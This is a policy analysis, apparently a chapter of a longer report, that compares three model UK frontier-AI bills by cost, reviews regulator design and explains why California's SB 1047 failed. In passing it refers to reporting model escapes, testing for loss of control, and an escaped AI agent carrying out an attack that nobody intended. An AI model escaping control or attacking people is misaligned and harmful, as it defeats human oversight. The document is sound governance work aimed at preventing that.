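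## Combining the tools in one bill

A regulator can stop a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger, and it usually finds out from a test, an audit or an incident report. Many tools depend on others in this way, so a drafter has to choose a set that works together.

### Tools that depend on each other

Suppose a regulator with no access to unreleased models notices 20% of the dangerous ones in time, while a regulator with access notices 70%. When the regulator raises a problem, the developer fixes it voluntarily 60% of the time. If the developer refuses, a stop order works 70% of the time.

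| Regulator's powers | Dangerous models fixed or stopped |
|---|---|
| Neither access nor a stop power | 12% |
| Stop power only | 18% |
| Access only | 42% |
| Both | 62% |

With these numbers, a stop power adds about 6 percentage points on its own and 20 when the regulator also has access. A country that can pass only one of the two should therefore choose access. But developers might fix fewer problems voluntarily if they knew nobody could force them to.

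Regulating foreign companies costs less when the regulator can use other governments' test results. If Britain tested 20 foreign models a year at £2 million each, it would spend £40 million. If it accepted another government's results for 15 of them, repeating only a tenth of each test, and fully tested the other five itself, it would spend £13 million. The saving depends on other governments running the tests and sharing the full results.

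How well a single national rule protects people depends on the duties it contains. If Congress replaced the three state laws with one disclosure law, eight developers would save about £4 million a year on the Illinois audits, but the change would also remove the only mandatory outside check on whether they follow their own frameworks. A safe harbor has the same weakness, because a certificate that nobody checks protects the developer from lawsuits without making anyone safer.

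### Tools that can replace each other

For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a bill can give the regulator power to stop the model quickly instead of requiring approval before release. If the regulator finds a problem a week after launch, the developer can switch the model off. That doesn't work for open-weight models, or for harms that happen within a day, so a bill that doesn't require approval for all models still needs to require a test before anyone publishes weights that could be dangerous.

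Duties on local companies can partly replace legal power over foreign ones. An order to a few cloud companies in London may protect more hospitals than a fine on an AI lab in Hangzhou. Lawsuits can replace detailed rules for ordinary failures, and free testing can replace compulsory testing for models below the threshold. A good embedded evaluator can replace a yearly auditor if the evaluator is equally independent.

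| Tool | Failure it addresses | Growth channel it burdens | Tool it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer has no plan, or hides a weak one | Compliance cost | Audits |
| Audits | A developer ignores its plan | Compliance cost | Disclosure, so that there is a plan to check |
| Pre-release testing | Nobody has noticed a dangerous ability | Delay and access | A stop power, in case the developer won't fix the problem |
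| Incident reporting | Authorities and other companies learn too late | Compliance cost | Whistleblower protection and a duty to monitor |
| Reach over foreign firms | Most developers are outside the country | Access, if developers leave | Recognition of foreign tests, duties on local hosts |
| Harmonization | Developers repeat the same work | Usually none | Strong common duties |
| Stop powers | A developer keeps a dangerous model in use | Access and predictable investment | Testing, incident reports and quick appeals |
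| Liability | Victims bear the cost of a developer's carelessness | Investment | Records that show what went wrong |
| Incentives | Small or foreign developers avoid the system | Public spending, not companies | Audits or tests that a developer can fail |

### Three model bills

The three bills below suit a country such as Britain that imports most of its frontier models. Each covers companies that supply a frontier model there, have spent more than £750 million on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The regulator can also designate a smaller developer, but must publish its evidence for doing so.

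The **Disclosure Bill** has four main clauses:

1. A covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it.
2. It must report any escape, theft of weights or serious harm within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk.
3. Nobody may punish a worker, including a contractor, for reporting a danger to the regulator.
4. The regulator may fine a developer up to 10% of its British sales.

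The **Safeguards Bill** keeps those clauses and adds four more:

5. The regulator must assign each developer an auditor, who checks every year whether the developer follows its framework.
6. A developer must give the AI Security Institute access to each frontier model at least 30 days before release, and to any model that does extensive work inside the company. It may release the model on schedule unless the regulator orders otherwise.
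7. A cloud company must not offer a covered open-weight model to British customers until the regulator has test results for that version.
8. The regulator may suspend a model for seven days on reasonable suspicion of catastrophic danger. Only a court may extend the order.

The **Approval Bill** keeps everything in the Safeguards Bill except the right to release on schedule, which it replaces with this text: "A developer must not release a new or substantially modified frontier model in the United Kingdom until the regulator approves it in writing. The regulator must decide within 30 days."

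### Comparing the costs

The Disclosure Bill doesn't delay AI use. Suppose the Safeguards Bill delays 7% of use by 30 days, mostly because cloud companies wait for tests of open-weight models, and the Approval Bill delays all use by 30 days. On the high OECD estimate, the delays would cost Britain about £0.2 billion a year under the Safeguards Bill and about £3.1 billion a year under the Approval Bill.

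The bills also cost money to follow and administer. The calculation below starts with the £80 million compliance cost assumed earlier. The Disclosure Bill adds £2 million for a small office. The Safeguards Bill adds £4 million for audits, £40 million for 20 model evaluations and £6 million for 50 regulatory staff. The Approval Bill needs twice as many evaluations and staff, because developers must submit modified models too.

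| | Disclosure Bill | Safeguards Bill | Approval Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of delay | About zero | £0.22 billion | £3.12 billion |
| Compliance and administration | £0.08 billion | £0.13 billion | £0.18 billion |
| Total | £0.08 billion | £0.35 billion | £3.30 billion |
| Break-even reduction, £100 billion harm | 0.08 points | 0.35 points | 3.3 points |
| Break-even reduction, £1 trillion harm | 0.008 points | 0.035 points | 0.33 points |

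To choose between the bills, a drafter also has to guess how much each would reduce the risk. Suppose the disaster has a 2% chance each year, and the three bills would prevent 10%, 30% and 40% of such disasters. The table shows each bill's yearly benefit after subtracting its cost.

| Size of the disaster | Disclosure Bill | Safeguards Bill | Approval Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | £0.1 billion | £0.3 billion | −£2.5 billion |
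| £1 trillion | £1.9 billion | £5.7 billion | £4.7 billion |
| £3 trillion | £5.9 billion | £17.7 billion | £20.7 billion |

The Approval Bill is the best choice if the disaster would cost more than about £1.5 trillion, or half of Britain's yearly output. On the low OECD estimate, this threshold falls to about £0.5 trillion. But a £3 trillion disaster is probably much less likely than a £100 billion one. If the yearly probability of a £3 trillion disaster were 0.2% instead of 2%, the Approval Bill would cost £0.9 billion a year more than it saved, and the Safeguards Bill would be the best of the three.

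The share of AI use that the Approval Bill delays matters even more. If approval delayed only 7% of use, the Approval Bill would cost just £0.05 billion a year more than the Safeguards Bill, and would be the better choice for any disaster costing more than about £23 billion. A regulator that could approve most models before their planned launch dates would remove much of the case against approval, but no government has yet shown that it can do this for frontier models.

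Importing models also weakens the case for approval, since a British delay doesn't stop criminals abroad from using a model that is already on sale there. If the Approval Bill prevented only 35% of disasters instead of 40%, a disaster would have to cost £3 trillion for that bill to beat the Safeguards Bill.

Developers might respond to the Safeguards Bill by withholding models. A year's lag on all AI use would cost £38 billion. For a £100 billion disaster, the Safeguards Bill loses its advantage over the Disclosure Bill if it creates even a 0.35% yearly chance that developers withhold models. For a £1 trillion disaster, it keeps its advantage until that chance reaches almost 10%. So a government that worries mainly about moderate disasters should be very careful to preserve access to models, while one that worries about pandemics can accept more risk of losing them.

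On balance, the Safeguards Bill seems the best choice for Britain. It lets releases go ahead on schedule, and the largest American developers already accept outside testing or auditors voluntarily. Before publishing the bill, the government should still ask each developer whether the access clause would change where it launches.

### A scientific institute and a regulator

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that drew on industry, academia and civil society, argues against making the AI Security Institute the regulator for the Safeguards Bill. The AI Security Institute has the specialists needed to run the bill, so appointing it would be the quickest option, but developers cooperate with it partly because it can't punish them. An engineer might discuss a strange test result with a scientist, but would probably call a lawyer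 before discussing it with an enforcement officer.

The Tony Blair Institute would make the AI institute legally independent and leave regulatory powers with other bodies. It points to Britain's National Data Guardian, who advises on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests a similar arrangement, in which the AI institute would advise an independent frontier AI regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise on cyber threats.

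Separation may not be enough to protect cooperation. Constantin cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if any new regulator is created. British hospitals and banks would want early warning of results like the institute's recent finding that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Voluntary access has failed before, however. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute could not test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for an oversight body "with teeth"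 to cover the whole AI supply chain. That is a much wider job than enforcing a frontier bill, and a small new regulator would struggle to do both.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the institute separate and put a small frontier AI unit inside an existing regulator. Parliament did something similar with online safety when it gave the powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, after first planning a new body. Ofcom already has lawyers, investigators and an appeals process. It lacks specialists in frontier models, but the institute could supply technical findings.

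The bill should control what information the institute shares with the regulator: "The Institute must tell the regulator if it finds that a model creates a serious and immediate danger. It must not otherwise share information that a developer gave it voluntarily for research." Developers could then speak freely about early experiments, but the institute would have to report an emergency even if that damaged its relationship with a developer. The regulator would, however, receive the full results of tests done under the access clause.

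The bill should also set a date for the institute to become independent. Ministers once planned independence for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, but never granted it. The Tony Blair Institute thinks this made the centre less effective.

### Staff and conflicts of interest

By September 2024, the government had allocated £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI and £400 million to the AI Security Institute until the end of the decade. The Tony Blair Institute argued that regulators needed substantially more funding. A government that follows its advice to separate the regulators' work from the AI Security Institute's has to fund both.

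Salaries are a small part of the cost. The 50 regulatory staff in the Safeguards Bill would cost £6 million a year at £120,000 each. If the regulator had to pay them £300,000 each to compete with AI companies, they would cost £15 million a year, and the break-even reduction for a £100 billion harm would rise by 0.009 percentage points. An annual fee of less than £2 million from each of eight developers would cover the £15 million.

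Hiring from the companies creates conflicts of interest. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected to a conflict involving Matt Clifford. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having a person step back from particular decisions.

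Paid work for a covered developer should count as one of those conflicts for a regulator. The bill could forbid it for board members and examiners, and make examiners wait six months before joining a company they have examined. A wait of several years would protect independence better, but many good specialists would refuse the job.

It also matters which part of government is responsible for the law. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (James Ball, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham split technology policy across several departments after taking office in July 2026. He abolished the technology department, and ministers admitted in September that parts of it had still not been assigned a new home, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). British laws usually give powers to "the Secretary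 of State" without naming a department, so the powers survive a reorganization, but the team that knows how to use them may not. Giving most of the work to the regulator would make the law less vulnerable to the next reorganization.

### What to leave to later regulations

The Tony Blair Institute recommends that the act itself leave out most technical details, including thresholds, rules on model access, evaluation methods and report formats. It argues that too little is known about testing to fix these in law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* similarly proposes three broad principles: a developer should not impose intolerable risks on society, should protect its models from theft, and should give regulators, business customers and users the information they need.

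Broad principles last longer, but a developer can't budget for a duty that ministers haven't written yet. Parliament also usually has to accept or reject regulations whole, whereas it can amend a bill. The act should set the limits of each power and leave the details to regulations.

| In the act | In regulations | In the regulator's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The harm the bill aims to prevent | Compute and spending thresholds, within a fixed range | How to count training compute |
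| The duty to give access | Which tests the institute runs | How developers can provide secure access |
| Incident deadlines | The contents of a report | Examples of reportable escapes |
| Grounds for a stop order and its maximum length | Types of evidence that support an order | How to contact the regulator at night |
| Maximum fines and the right to appeal | Fees | How to settle minor breaches |

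Delegation can also let a government avoid a duty by never writing the regulations. The bill can prevent this with a default: "If no regulations under this section are in force 12 months after this Act passes, the tests in Schedule 1 apply." The schedule could list the institute's existing tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Developers would know from the start which tests they would face if ministers missed the deadline, and ministers would have a reason to meet it.

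The Tony Blair Institute mentions giving ministers interim powers while the government decides whether to create a new regulator. This would bring a power to stop models into force at least a year sooner. But ministers may hesitate to stop a popular company's model, or act too quickly when a newspaper demands it. Any use of the interim powers should therefore need court approval after seven days, and the powers should expire after two years.

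### Phased duties, reviews and expiry

Duties that depend on new staff should start later than those that don't.

| Months after the act passes | What begins |
|---|---|
| 0 | Whistleblower protection and the emergency stop power |
| 3 | Incident reporting |
| 6 | Safety frameworks |
| 12 | Access for the institute and tests of open-weight models |
| 18 | Compliance audits |
| 36 | First full review |

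A stop power does little before the regulator has access to models, as the earlier calculation showed. But it imposes almost no burden until someone uses it, so there is no reason to delay it.

A review after three years should examine how many days each duty delayed models, how much developers spent complying, which tests found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it. Counting disasters wouldn't show whether the law worked, because there would probably be none with or without it. Even the evidence from tests will be limited. If the institute tests 20 models a year and finds nothing serious in three years, the true rate of serious problems could still be about 5%, or one model a year, so Parliament shouldn't abolish the tests just because one review period produced no serious findings.

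Expiry clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, force politicians to look at the evidence. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its temporary powers to expire after two years and required the House of Commons to vote on them every six months. An expiry clause for the whole frontier bill would be dangerous because protections could disappear during an election or an unrelated dispute. US legal protections for sharing cyber-threat information lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress restored them only in mid-November.

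A drafter could set an expiry date for the expensive duties and make the cheap ones permanent. In the Safeguards Bill, the access and audit clauses would end after five years unless Parliament renewed them, while incident reporting and whistleblower protection would continue. The Approval Bill would need a shorter limit, perhaps two years, because its 30-day delay costs £3.1 billion for each extra year it stays in force.

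### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product in a limited setting under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to sort X-rays for six months, with a radiologist checking every result, before the health regulator decides how to approve such systems. During the trial, the company learns what the rules require and the regulator learns how the technology fails.

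The British government prefers this approach over new duties on developers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness argued that static regulation may be a poor fit for AI and pointed to the AI Growth Lab, a government initiative, as a way to build trust over time. MLex's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* reports that the legislative program announced in May 2026 included sandboxing powers in a Regulating for Growth Bill and left wider questions about AI regulation open.

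Sandboxes work well for driverless vehicles, drones and medical software because officials can limit who is exposed to the risk. They are much less useful for catastrophic risks from a frontier model. Millions of people may already have it, and a small trial in a hospital would not reveal whether the model can help someone make a virus.

The two policies can still support each other. If the institute had already tested a model, a hospital would be safer trying an AI system built on it, and the hospital's regulator could concentrate on medical errors. The Safeguards Bill needs one sentence to keep sandboxes from weakening it: "No sandbox may suspend a developer's duty to report an incident, to give access to a model or to obey a stop order."

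### Testing the Safeguards Bill against the committee's checklist

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs began work on AI safety on October 13. They heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. *Guardrails for growth* followed five weeks later. The ten gaps it identifies are a useful test for this bill because the committee chose them without the bill in mind.

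| Gap in British law | Does the Safeguards Bill close it? |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Partly. A purpose clause can define the harm, but nobody sets an acceptable probability |
| Legal powers for access to models | Yes, for developers that supply Britain |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly. Auditors check compliance and the institute tests models, but nobody certifies that a framework is adequate |
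| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly. Access covers internal models, but British inspectors can't supervise training in California |
| Safety evidence before release | Partly. The institute can test first, but the developer doesn't have to prove safety |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Yes, within Britain |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Partly. Cloud companies must wait for tests, but private users can still download weights |
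| Liability and redress | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes for workers in Britain, though staff abroad depend mainly on local law |

So the bill closes four gaps, narrows five and leaves one open. Adding a right to sue would address the open gap: "A person who suffers harm because a developer breached this Act may claim damages." Victims would still have to show that the breach caused the harm, which is hard after a biological attack, but the audit and incident records would help.

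Defining acceptable risk is harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government should make such decisions, with advice from scientists, and answer to Parliament for them. The bill could require ministers to publish a maximum yearly probability for each type of disaster and put it to a vote. The first numbers would be rough, but developers would no longer have to choose society's risk limits.

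Only the Approval Bill fully closes the gap in safety evidence before release, but its high cost is a good reason to leave the gap partly open for most models. The case for closing it is much stronger for open-weight models, because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

The committee also lists five approaches that it thinks may all be necessary, and warns that each is limited on its own.

| Approach | Place in the Safeguards Bill |
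|---|---|
| Targeted laws for known risks | The bill is one |
| A legal duty on developers to prevent harm | Missing, but one clause could add it |
| A digital rights framework | Needs a separate law on how organizations use AI |
| Criminal penalties for misusing models | Mostly in existing laws on hacking and biological weapons |
| International cooperation and a convention | Recognition of foreign tests helps, but other governments must agree |

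A duty to prevent harm would cover dangers that the other clauses miss, but it would create some uncertainty for investors. Limiting the duty to catastrophic harm would reduce that uncertainty. Criminal law can punish someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, but offences such as hacking usually require intent, and an escaped AI agent could carry out an attack that nobody intended. The duty to prevent harm would fit that case better than a new crime.

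Putting all five approaches into one bill would be a mistake, because a dispute over digital rights could delay incident reporting for years. The committee asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing, proposed and new laws fit together. That strategy should include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which could partly close the gaps in access and reporting for companies that supply essential services.

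Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which would be by January 18, 2027. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has already rejected compulsory testing before release. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Both have a point, because Britain can't remove the danger from a model in use abroad, but it can learn about that model earlier and protect its own hospitals.

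### Why California's SB 1047 failed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and the California Legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, hire auditors, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. It would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

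In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He worried that it could give the public "a false sense of security." He also criticized the bill for applying strict rules to a large model's basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting.

The objection about size can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold and covers small models no better than SB 1047 would have. The two bills differed most in what they required developers to do.

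The shutdown duty was one of the most controversial provisions, according to CSIS. Open-weight developers feared being held responsible for copies they couldn't switch off. Amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control, but it still seemed to threaten companies that built products on those models. The duties on computing companies created another group of opponents. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and EU negotiators never considered similar duties on computing companies.

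Political conditions made these choices harder to defend. California would have been the first state with a frontier law, the leading companies were based there, and nobody could point to a serious accident. OpenAI opposed the bill. Only weeks before the veto, Anthropic concluded that amendments had left the bill's benefits probably outweighing its costs.

Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. By September, a less demanding bill from Wiener had reached Newsom. The report helped because Newsom could sign a law that followed advice he had asked for.

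SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the duties on computing companies and the audit together, so it is unclear whether any one of them caused the veto. Illinois has since enacted an audit, so a bill can pass with one. The combination was probably too much for a first law. The Safeguards Bill runs a similar risk, because its clause on cloud companies could unite the same opponents. If that clause endangered the rest of the bill, ministers could move it to a later one and rely on the institute's tests and public warnings in the meantime.

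### Why the British bill never appeared

In August 2023, a committee of MPs urged the UK's previous Conservative government to include a "tightly focused" AI law in that November's King's Speech. The committee warned that an election could otherwise delay one until the end of 2025 (Gilbert + Tobin, *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose not to rush. By February 2024 his government accepted that binding rules would probably become necessary eventually, but it didn't propose any.

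In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." After winning the election, the government said in the King's Speech only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and didn't commit to a bill in the first parliamentary session.

In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute described press reports that the planned bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. Sixteen major companies had made such commitments in Seoul that May. The plan was lighter than the Safeguards Bill and much lighter than SB 1047, so the choice of tools was not the main problem.

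*From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that ministers feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. In opposition, Peter Kyle had demanded binding rules, but as technology secretary he spoke of the need for "humility" toward companies that spent more on innovation than the British state. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made a dispute with American companies riskier. In January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "test AI long before we regulate."

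A copyright dispute between technology firms and the creative industries then made it harder to limit the bill to safety rules for a few companies. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies follow British copyright law when training models sold in Britain. The Lords eventually gave way, and the government was expected to return to the issue in a "comprehensive" AI bill.

By October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan was citing copyright law as a reason not to legislate. He claimed that it already makes developing a frontier language model in Britain illegal, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the law, because a developer can train on licensed material and usually risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution. Narayan's argument also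 doesn't address the main problem for a country that imports AI models, because British copyright law doesn't stop a company from training a model in the United States and selling it in London.

The AI Security Institute's success may also have contributed to the delay. Ministers could get early access to many models without a law, so they had less reason to risk an argument. That is sensible while companies cooperate, but it leaves Britain with few powers if one stops.

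Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code for AI, and the committee is gathering evidence on an international convention. An agreement would address Reynolds's point that no country can solve the problem alone, though it could take years to negotiate. Ministers could introduce the Disclosure Bill first, without copyright or digital rights attached. The largest developers already have similar duties in the EU and California, so they would have little reason to withhold a model because of the bill.
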